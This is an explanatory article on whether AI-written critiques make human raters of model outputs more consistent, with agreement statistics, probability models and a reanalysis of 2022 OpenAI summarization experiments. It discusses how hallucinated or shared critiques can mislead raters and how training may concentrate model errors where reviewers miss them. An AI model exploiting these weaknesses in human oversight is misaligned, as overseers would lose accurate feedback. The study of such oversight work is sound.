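# Effect of AI-written critiques on the consistency of human evaluators

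## AI-written critiques, rater agreement and how agreement is measured

An AI-written critique is a comment in which a language model points out a supposed flaw in a piece of work, usually an answer, a summary or some code that a language model wrote. The reader is usually a rater, a person whose job is to judge that work. Developers of language models depend on raters, who overlook many errors and often disagree with each other. Experiments since 2022 have shown that raters find more flaws when they can see critiques, but far fewer experiments have tested whether raters also agree more. A good critique might direct every rater to the same mistake. But language models also raise false or petty objections, which some raters will accept and others will dismiss.

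Ratings matter because developers train models on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps. The developer first samples outputs from a model and asks people to evaluate them, most often by choosing the better of two. The developer then fits another model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An answer's true quality affects this process only through what the raters notice, so if they overlook a kind of error, the reward model does not learn to penalize it. The paper cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

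Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. In the formal model that Casper and colleagues set out, feedback depends on the rater, the example and random noise, and current techniques treat differences between raters as part of the noise. That is reasonable if the differences are careless mistakes, which average out as more ratings are collected. If they reflect different standards, the reward model learns the majority's standard and the minority's is lost. Three early RLHF papers, from 2020 and 2022, reported that raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

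### What a critique contains

Suppose someone asks a model why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. The model answers that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, that air pressure is lower in the mountains, and that water boils at a higher temperature there, so the pasta takes longer. Another model then writes a critique with three points.

The critique's first point, that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, identifies a real flaw, since the answer has the mechanism backwards. Its second point, that the boiling point at standard pressure is closer to 99.97 °C than to 100 °C, is a nitpick, which is a true criticism too minor to matter to the rating. Its third point, that air pressure rises with altitude, is a hallucinated flaw, which is a claimed flaw that does not exist.

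A rater can use a reference book to check whether a flaw alleged in a critique is hallucinated. Nitpicks are harder to judge, because how much a true criticism matters depends on what the answer is for. An error of 0.03 degrees doesn't matter to a cook but might matter to someone calibrating a thermometer. Two raters can therefore accept every fact in a critique and still disagree about whether one of its points should lower the score.

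### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Accuracy means agreement with a known truth. To measure it, researchers need reference flaws, which are flaws they know about in advance, usually because someone inserted them. With a set of flawed and sound answers, they can compute a rater's detection rate (the share of flawed answers the rater marks as flawed) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers the rater marks as flawed).

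Inter-rater agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers, as long as two or more people judge the same items. Two raters who pass every answer without reading it agree perfectly and have a detection rate of zero. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the general point about tests of AI agents in which a language model plays the user. If the simulated user behaves unlike real people, a panel of judges may still score the resulting conversations identically, but their agreement shows only that they all saw the same distorted material. The same caution applies when raters all read the same critique.

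Intra-rater consistency is how often one rater gives an item the same judgement a second time. Without it, disagreement between two raters is hard to interpret. If two raters have identical standards but each slips at random on one in ten binary judgements, they will agree when both are right or both slip, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the time. Each would also repeat their own earlier judgements only 82% of the time. A researcher who knew only the agreement between the two might wrongly attribute their disagreements to different standards.

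Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured this in language models that act as judges. They ran each model three times with the same prompt and settings, on a task where the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source article. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Llama 3.1 agreed with itself at 0.33, a DeepSeek model at 0.63 and Qwen 3 at 0.79. People may be more or less consistent than these models, but the experiment shows that a single judge can disagree with itself substantially.

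The meaning of an agreement figure also depends on what the raters judged. In some studies, each rater reads an answer alongside critiques and judges the answer. In others, the rater judges the critique, for instance by choosing the more helpful of two or by marking the nitpicks in it. A paper may call either figure inter-rater agreement, but the two can differ. In the pasta example, three raters might agree about the critique, all accepting the point about boiling temperature and rejecting the one about air pressure. One might still fail the answer because its explanation is backwards, while another gives it partial credit because pasta does take longer to cook in the mountains. Or all three might fail the answer but disagree about whether the remark about 99.97 °C deserved a mention.

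To test directly whether AI-written critiques make raters agree more about answers, researchers would have at least two people rate a set of answers with critiques in view and at least two people rate the same answers without them, then compare agreement in the two conditions. Much of the published data instead concern agreement about the critiques themselves. Those data help in judging how good the critiques are, but they don't show whether critiques make raters agree more about answers.

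### Four ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do depends on the number of labels and how often raters use each one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement one would expect if both raters assigned labels at random while keeping to their usual rates. Then

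κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that. Take an invented case in which two raters judge the same 100 answers:

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: flawed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 answers. But each calls 94% of the answers sound, so by chance they would both say "sound" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both say "flawed" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. The low value reflects real disagreement about which answers are flawed, since of the ten answers that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only two. The other 90 agreements are on answers that neither rater flagged.

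Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' labels pooled together. For the table above, it is also 0.29. Alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa, which, as Caban explains, suits exactly two fixed raters who both judge every item. Alpha can be used with any number of raters, even if the raters change or some ratings are missing. It can also take account of distance on a scale, so that a gap of one star counts for less than a gap of three. Caban calls Cohen's kappa "mathematically invalid" for a changing pool of crowd workers. That is a little strong, since researchers often compute kappa for each pair of raters who share enough items and then average the results, but alpha is the more natural choice for the pools of contractors who usually rate model output.

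Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised for data in which most items get the same label, uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters give one of the labels. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard items, and that few items can have been hard if nearly all of them get the same label. For the table above, expected agreement falls from 88.7% under kappa to 11.3%, and AC1 is 0.91.

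The same 100 judgements therefore give 0.29 or 0.91, depending on how one defines chance agreement. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, two raters each use one label 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5% and an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. With 100 answers, this means that each rater flags five and they never flag the same one. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 is 0.89. AC1 on its own therefore overstates agreement when the purpose of rating is to catch rare flaws.

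Skewed labels are common in practice. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people read research papers and record, among other things, whether each paper gave the raters' nation of origin. Few papers did. The readers agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.052. The researchers attributed the low alpha to the scarcity of positive cases, not to real disagreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern with three language models as the raters: percent agreement on one category was high, but kappa was low because the labels were very unbalanced. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of annotations and most labels were "correct", so the researchers added a prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two labels, this is twice the percent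 agreement minus one, so it does not take into account how common each label is.

The dependence on label frequency is a particular problem for experiments on critiques, because critiques are supposed to change how often raters say "flawed". Suppose the two raters in the table judge the same 100 answers again, this time with critiques, and each flags 30 answers instead of 6, but they still disagree on eight.

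| | Each rater flags 6 of 100 | Each rater flags 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The critiques leave percent agreement unchanged, raise kappa and alpha sharply, and lower AC1 slightly. The rise in kappa reflects a real change, since both raters now flag 26 of the 34 answers that either of them flags, compared with 2 of 10 before. Yet the number of answers with conflicting verdicts is still eight, and a developer who wants cleaner training labels may care most about that number. The safest practice is to publish the full table of counts for each condition, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

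There is no settled threshold for good agreement. On a widely used scale from the behavioural sciences, a kappa above 0.41 is moderate and one above 0.61 is substantial. Caban argues that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, rising to 0.80 when scores are used to decide whether to deploy a system. For measuring the effect of critiques, the absolute level of agreement matters less than how much agreement differs between raters with and without critiques on the same answers.

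### How often studies report agreement

Many studies publish no agreement figure. In the largest recent count, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks (tasks in which people label, rate or write text) from 1,603 papers at the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. They found no agreement statistic for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021 and 1,103 of 1,901 tasks (58%) in 2022–2025.

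These shares somewhat overstate how often papers neglect to report agreement, because they include tasks with one rater per item and tasks in which people wrote free text, where agreement does not apply. The sample may have the opposite effect. The researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", and they warn that papers which mention their human raters there may also document them better than most. The model used to extract the data was also imperfect, matching the human reference reading 84% of the time on which agreement statistic a paper reports.

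Among recent tasks with a named agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for three or more raters) and Cohen's kappa are about equally common, and each appears more than twice as often as percent agreement. AC1 is rare enough that Kunilovskaya and colleagues listed it under "other". They also found that papers document their raters less fully when people evaluate a model's output than when people build a dataset. Rating answers with the help of critiques is one way of evaluating model output.

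Smaller surveys found similar results. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 review of 135 papers on text generation, only 18% of which analysed agreement. Caban found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, though he picked the papers by hand and checked his coding against three language models instead of other people. Data on intra-rater consistency are even scarcer. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe them as completely missing from the human ratings in existing benchmarks for generated text, although they say essay graders, physical therapists and clinical diagnosticians routinely report them.

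## Why catching more flaws can raise or lower agreement

If only one rater in ten notices a subtle error in an answer, two raters picked at random will usually agree, because both will usually pass it. If a critique helps five in ten notice the error, two raters will give opposite verdicts half the time, so the raters become more accurate but less consistent. If the critique helps nine in ten notice it, two raters will usually agree again, this time on the right verdict.

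The simple probability calculations below show when catching more flaws raises agreement and when it lowers it. Their error rates are invented for illustration.

### A model with two error rates

Let a share q of all answers be flawed. Each rater flags a flawed answer with probability d (the detection rate) and a sound answer with probability f (the false-alarm rate). These rates are the same for all raters, and once we know whether an answer is flawed, one rater's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Medical statisticians study the same set-up and, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, describe two evaluators by their sensitivity (d) and specificity (1 − f).

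Two raters agree on a flawed answer if both flag it, with probability d², or if both pass it, with probability (1 − d)². The same reasoning applies to sound answers, with f in place of d. Weighting the two kinds of answer by how common they are gives

agreement = q(d² + (1 − d)²) + (1 − q)(f² + (1 − f)²).

For kappa, let p be the share of all answers that a rater flags, so that p = qd + (1 − q)f. Two raters who flagged answers at random at this rate would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The raters in the model disagree with probability 2[qd(1 − d) + (1 − q)f(1 − f)]. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, which simplifies to

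κ = q(1 − q)(d − f)² / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no verdict, and the numerator is the part of that variance due to the difference between flawed and sound answers. So kappa here is also an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from the answers rather than from raters' errors. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, review derivations of kappa and three related statistics as both measures of agreement and intraclass correlations.

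In these formulas, percent agreement depends on how far d and f each lie from 50%, while kappa depends mainly on the gap between d and f. A critique can easily raise one measure while lowering the other. The table compares three situations in which half the answers are flawed.

| | Unassisted | Good critiques | Critiques with false criticisms that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
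| False-alarm rate f | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agreement on flawed answers | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on sound answers | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Overall agreement | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Good critiques double the detection rate and leave false alarms unchanged, but overall agreement falls from 70% to 67%. Raters mostly agreed on flawed answers without critiques because most of them missed the flaws, but critiques leave them split 60 to 40 on those answers. Kappa rises from 0.06 to 0.27 because verdicts depend much more on whether the answer is flawed. AC1 falls, so whether raters look more or less consistent again depends on the statistic.

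When raters also accept false criticisms, they detect just as many flaws, but agreement drops to 52% and kappa to 0.04, barely better than chance. An experiment that measured only detection would show no difference between these misleading critiques and the good ones.

The dip in percent agreement is temporary if critiques keep improving. As detection rises from 30%, agreement on flawed answers stays below its original level until detection passes 70%. At 90% detection, with false alarms still at 10%, overall agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.64.

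Kappa also doesn't show whether raters flag flawed answers more often than sound ones, because its formula squares the gap between d and f. Raters who flag 60% of sound answers and only 10% of flawed ones would have a kappa of 0.27, the same as for good critiques in the table. Kappa also changes with the share of flawed answers. If only one answer in ten is flawed, kappa for the good critiques falls from 0.27 to 0.18, although the raters are just as able. Assisted and unassisted raters therefore need to judge the same answers, or at least sets with the same share of flawed answers.

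### When raters read the same critique

Raters who read the same text probably don't judge independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI help, describes a new form of social influence in which many people privately consult a single source. People who never speak to each other can make the same mistake if they all got it from that source.

Suppose a language model writes critiques of flawed answers, and half of its critiques name the real flaw. Raters catch the flaw 90% of the time when the critique names it and 20% of the time when it does not. Each rater then catches the flaw 55% of the time overall.

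Suppose a critique names the flaw in half of all flawed answers, and each rater catches 90% of the flaws that are named and 20% of those that aren't. Each rater then catches 55% of flaws overall, whether or not raters see the same critique. If two raters see the same critique, they agree on 82% of the answers whose flaw it names (0.9² + 0.1²) and on 68% of the rest (0.2² + 0.8²), or 75% overall. If each rater sees a freshly sampled critique, one may learn of the flaw while the other does not, and they agree only about 50% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). A developer could therefore raise agreement on flawed answers by about 25 percentage points by showing everyone the same critique, without helping anyone catch more flaws.

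Sharing a critique also leads raters to agree on mistakes. If a critique alleges a hallucinated flaw in a sound answer and 90% of raters accept it, two raters will agree 82% of the time, usually that the answer is flawed. If they saw no critique and each had a 10% false-alarm rate, they would also agree 82% of the time, but usually that the answer is sound.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can also rise without raters becoming more accurate. Suppose half the answers are flawed and raters detect 90% of the flaws. Critiques allege a hallucinated flaw in half of the sound answers, and raters accept it 90% of the time. They flag 10% of the other sound answers. Each rater is right 70% of the time, whether or not raters share critiques. If they share critiques, they agree on 82% of answers and kappa is 0.57. If each sees a separately generated critique, with the same chance of a hallucinated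 flaw, they agree on 66% and kappa is 0.19. Sharing critiques raises kappa because raters see hallucinated flaws on the same answers and usually accept them.

Tian and colleagues built a simulation that allows for this sort of dependence, which they say many earlier comparisons of agreement statistics left out. In their simulation, each rater is either certain about an item, and then always right, or uncertain, and then possibly wrong. Two raters can be uncertain about the same items, and can be right or wrong together. The benchmark for "true" agreement counts this correlation even when both raters are wrong. Across 562,500 combinations of settings, AC1 was closest to the benchmark, with a median error of −0.009, while kappa and similar statistics typically fell 0.07 to 0.08 below it. This benchmark is reasonable for choosing a statistic to measure whether raters behave alike, but it is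 a poor way to judge critiques, since a hallucinated flaw that everyone accepted would count as true agreement.

Sampling a new critique for each rater reduces the dependence but probably does not remove it, because a language model tends to overlook the same flaws each time. Research on language models as judges suggests this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

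These figures are for verdicts, and critiques might behave differently. But in the example above, if the correlation between two critiques in whether they name the flaw were 0.5, raters with separate critiques would agree on about 63% of flawed answers, roughly halfway between the 50% for independent critiques and the 75% for a shared one.

### Averaging over raters

Consistent raters are useful mainly because a developer needs fewer of them to get a reliable label. Inconsistent raters can also produce reliable labels if there are enough of them and their errors cancel out. If five independent raters each err 30% of the time, the majority errs only about 16% of the time. But if a misleading critique causes all five to make the same error, the majority makes it too, and adding more raters who read that critique would not help.

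According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, majority voting works only if each person is right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Unassisted raters can fail the first condition on flawed answers. If the detection rate is 30%, most raters miss a given flaw, so a majority vote detects it less often than a single rater would. The next table applies a vote of five independent raters to the same three situations as before.

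| | Unassisted | Good critiques | Critiques with false criticisms that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Flawed answers that the majority flags | 16% | 68% | 68% |
| Sound answers that the majority flags | 1% | 1% | 32% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 58% | 84% | 68% |

Good critiques lower percent agreement slightly, but they raise the share of flaws the majority catches from 16% to 68%. In this example, even critiques with false criticisms make the majority right more often than no critiques do. Individual raters are right 60% of the time in both cases, and they agree with each other far less when they have these critiques. The majority still improves because each rater with critiques does better than chance on both flawed and sound answers. This advantage depends on raters accepting different false criticisms. If they all see the same one, their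 false alarms will coincide and much of the benefit will disappear.

How much a vote loses through shared errors depends on their correlation. Survey statisticians use a formula from Leslie Kish for the effective number of independent raters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. In the example in which half the critiques name the flaw, sharing one critique gives a correlation of about 0.49 on flawed answers, so five raters are worth about 1.7. Their majority catches 52% of flaws, slightly less than one rater alone. With independent critiques, the majority catches 59%. The difference is larger if the developer wants to know whether anyone noticed a problem: at least one of the five flags 98% of flawed answers when the critiques are independent, and 84% when the raters share one.

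Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, found no direct measurement of this correlation among RLHF raters. There is better evidence for language models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority label from 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model.

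Kohli also found that when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been roughly 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, so written reasoning may not make judges more independent.

Kohli estimated that people did better, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But he calculated this by drawing labels from the pooled answers to each item, as if the annotators were interchangeable. This method accounts for items that mislead many people, but it would miss correlations between particular people who had the same training. The annotators also had no shared critique to read.

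Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges built from five open-weight models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. More accurate judges therefore don't necessarily make more independent errors. The same may be true of human raters who become more accurate by reading critiques, though this experiment involved no people and no critiques.

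An effective number also does not predict how accurate a vote will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Something similar could happen if some raters trust critiques and others ignore them.

The same problem affects the analysis of experiments. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. On one part of their data, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once. If five raters each judge the same 100 answers in a critique experiment, the researchers have 100 independent observations, not 500.

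When raters give scores instead of verdicts, an exact rule describes the trade-off between accuracy and agreement. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) gives it as "group error = individual error - predictive diversity". Group error is the squared error of the average score, individual error is the average of the raters' squared errors, and predictive diversity is the average squared distance of their scores from the average score.

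Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10 and three raters give it 2, 5 and 8. Individual error and diversity are both 6, and the average score is exactly right. Now suppose all three read the same overcritical comment and give the answer 3. Individual error falls to 4 and diversity falls to zero, so the raters agree perfectly, but their average score is now two points too low.

Atwell and Twyman also ran two experiments, with 947 and 1,198 participants, in which people predicted inflation or estimated the number of candies in a bowl with the help of various decision aids. Groups whose members chose their own aids made more accurate estimates, on average, than groups whose members received the same aids at random. The gain came from people using aids with different errors, not from most people finding the best one. This suggests that a developer who plans to average several ratings might do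 better to show raters critiques from different models, even if some are weaker. The experiments did not test critiques, so this is a guess.

### Averaging over answers

A reward model learns from many thousands of answers, so errors that don't cancel out among the raters of one answer can still cancel out across answers. If a critic makes unrelated mistakes on different answers, each mistake can mislead every rater of one answer, but across the dataset the mistakes look like random noise and give the reward model no pattern to learn. But if the critic regularly objects to the same thing, such as an unusual but correct programming style, the reward model learns to penalize that style.

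Reward models can stay fairly accurate even when many of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on clean data. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomized, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. With entirely random labels it was 53%, about what guessing would give.

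A systematic shift in the preference ratings also did little damage in the experiment, so a consistent error is not always harmful. Such a shift may mostly change how strong a preference appears, whereas a hallucinated flaw can change which answer is preferred.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze a systematic error that affects which answer wins. They hypothesize that stress may alter raters' preferences, which they have not yet tested, but their mathematics applies to any influence on raters. The average preference shifts by the share of ratings affected multiplied by the change in the probability of preferring one response. For example, if the influence affects 20% of ratings and shifts that probability by 0.15, the average shifts by 0.03. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions only measures the distorted average more precisely.

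Correlation between raters makes the average less precise without shifting it. In an illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent ratings. A critic that errs at random on each answer mainly reduces the developer's information in this way. Using more answers can make up for that loss, but not for a critic's consistent bias.

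A small bias can also grow during training. In the standard model of preference data, moving a preference from 50% to 53% increases the difference in reward between the two responses by 0.12. The developer then trains the language model on these rewards, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, the odds of the favoured response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds more than triple.

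Research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, treats random and systematic error separately. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that a protocol can overcome random noise in human judgements by sampling enough of them, and also requires it to be robust to systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' own biases can produce systematic errors, so these need not come from a critique.

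Training an AI system can make its raters' errors more systematic over time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, nearly all unassisted raters will miss the flaws that survive training. They would therefore agree closely with one another, and useful critiques would at first reduce that agreement.

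### Simplifications in the model

The model treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but real flaws vary. Suppose unassisted raters catch 60% of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, and the two are equally common. The average detection rate is 30%, as in the first table, but raters agree on 76% of flawed answers instead of 58%, because they all miss the subtle flaws. If critiques raise detection of the subtle flaws to 60%, overall agreement falls from 79% to 67%, a drop of 12 points compared with 3 in the simple model. Experiments with many subtle flaws are therefore especially likely to show lower percent agreement when critiques help raters find flaws.

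The model also assumes that raters are equally able and have the same standards. Nitpicks are likely to break this assumption. Suppose a strict rater fails 60% of sound answers after reading nitpicks about them, and a lenient rater fails none. Their average false-alarm rate is 30%, and two identical raters with that rate would agree on 58% of sound answers. The strict and lenient raters agree on only 40%. If they rated the same answers again, the strict rater would repeat 52% of the original verdicts and the lenient rater all of them, for an average of 76%. The gap between 76% and 40% comes from their different standards, so an experiment on critiques should have some raters judge the same answers twice to detect such differences.

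Researchers in other fields have methods for separating these sources of disagreement. The veterinary study *Evaluating observer agreement of scoring systems for foot integrity and footrot lesions* uses statistician John Uebersax's model, in which each observer perceives the severity of a sheep's lesion with some random error and then applies personal thresholds to choose a score. A similar model could show whether critiques reduce the random error in how raters perceive an answer or bring the raters' thresholds closer together.

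The restriction to yes-or-no labels matters more, because much RLHF data consists of choices between two answers. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². When a is above 50%, agreement rises with accuracy, so raising a from 60% to 75% raises agreement from 52% to 62.5%. If most raters already pick the better answer, critiques can lower agreement only by making them less accurate. But most raters may prefer the worse answer if it is fluent and its error is well hidden. A critique that then raised accuracy from 20% to 50% would cut agreement from 68% to 50%.

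## The summarization experiments of 2022

Much of the evidence that AI-written critiques help raters goes back to one set of experiments at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries and found that raters noticed more flaws when they could read the critiques. The experiments could not show whether raters also agreed more, because no two raters judged the same answer under the same condition. The paper does contain some indirect evidence on consistency, and it suggests that critiques might settle disagreements between raters.

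The models were far weaker than current ones. They were similar in kind to GPT-3 and learned to write critiques by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues thought such a model was unlikely to write a critique that no human rater would have written. A stronger critic might point out flaws that raters would never have thought of, but it might also argue more convincingly for flaws that don't exist. The results are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect is with today's models.

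The task was topic-based summarization, in which a person or model reads a passage and answers a question such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?" OpenAI's contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They also wrote critiques of the model's answers, and the model learned to imitate those critiques.

The critic learned from the same pool of contractors that it later assisted, so its critiques probably reflected their usual standards. Reading the critiques might bring an unusual rater's judgments closer to everyone else's, which would raise agreement whether or not those standards are good.

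### The main experiment

Each question in the main experiment had three answers. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest answer and a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The passages were longer than those in the critic's training data because Saunders and colleagues expected critiques to help more when there was more to read.

Raters had to write as many different criticisms of an answer as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted each would be. They could adopt a critique and then edit it, though they edited only 15% of those they adopted. Every rater scored the answer from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect, and labelled each criticism as minor, medium, major or critical.

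Assisted raters found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters in about the same time. They criticized 78% of the model's answers and gave those answers a mean rating of 4.9, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted raters.

In an earlier trial, raters wrote more criticisms when they saw more critiques, averaging 0.74 per answer with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. If showing more critiques makes raters criticize more answers, it can also change how often they agree.

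Raters found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest gain was in minor ones. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, meaning the summary left something out. Raters can easily disagree about such points because they may have different ideas of how much a short summary should include. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team, gives a typical example. The model had summarized a text about a cricket tournament and then critiqued the summary, saying it should name the winners. The commentator saw how this helped but found it unsatisfying, partly because it was unclear how the summary should balance length and detail.

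### Checking for false criticisms

The increase in criticisms does not by itself show that raters became more accurate, since they might have accepted false or petty points from the critic. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore used the misleading answers, whose writers had recorded the intended flaw. Those writers then checked whether the raters had found it and whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

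| Misleading answers | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the intended flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The margins in the table are one standard error. The 18-percentage-point gain in detection is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

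Assisted raters wrote more criticisms, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so they also wrote more invalid ones. Calculated from the number of valid criticisms and their share of the total, invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 per answer without assistance to 0.39 with it. That is an increase of roughly 70%, compared with 55% for valid criticisms. The difference between the two increases means little, because the numbers are small and one person judged the validity of each criticism. But the rise in invalid criticisms gives raters more false points to disagree about.

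The check also covered only answers that had been deliberately made worse. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires answers known to be sound, and the experiment had none. The honest human answers come closest, but some contained real mistakes. One said that two characters worked at a court when they worked at a golf course. The assisted rater reported this error, while the unassisted rater gave the answer a perfect score.

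### Why the design cannot measure agreement

Raters judged three kinds of answer, each with or without critiques, which made six conditions. Saunders and colleagues assigned six raters to each question, one per condition, so each answer received one assisted and one unassisted rating. They could compare those two ratings, but they could not calculate inter-rater agreement among assisted raters or among unassisted raters.

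As an illustration, the published rates can be put into the formula for agreement between two independent raters, p² + (1 − p)², where p is now the share of raters who report a flaw.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Share who found the intended flaw in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Agreement if raters were independent | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Share who criticized the model's answers | 54% | 78% |
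| Agreement if raters were independent | 0.50 | 0.66 |

These agreement figures were calculated rather than measured. Agreement falls for the misleading answers because critiques bring the detection rate closer to 50%, and rises for the model's answers because critiques move the rate further from 50%.

Raters agree more often than they would if their judgments were independent when some flaws are obvious and others subtle, so the figure that assumes independence is a minimum for raters drawn at random from a large pool. Actual agreement on the intended flaws could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 1 without critiques and from 0.51 to 1 with them.

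Critiques could create such variation. Suppose that the critic names the intended flaw in 29% of misleading answers, that 90% of raters then report it, and that raters find the flaw 27% of the time in the other misleading answers. The overall detection rate is 45%, as in the experiment. If all assisted raters see the same critiques, they agree on 67% of the misleading answers, compared with 61% for unassisted raters. The published detection rates are therefore compatible with agreement falling by ten points or rising by six.

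The same problem arises with the model's answers, 78% of which assisted raters criticize. Every assisted rater could criticize the same 78%, in which case they would agree perfectly. Or each rater could have a 78% chance of criticizing any given answer, in which case two raters would agree 66% of the time. Both possibilities produce the same data when each answer has only one assisted rater.

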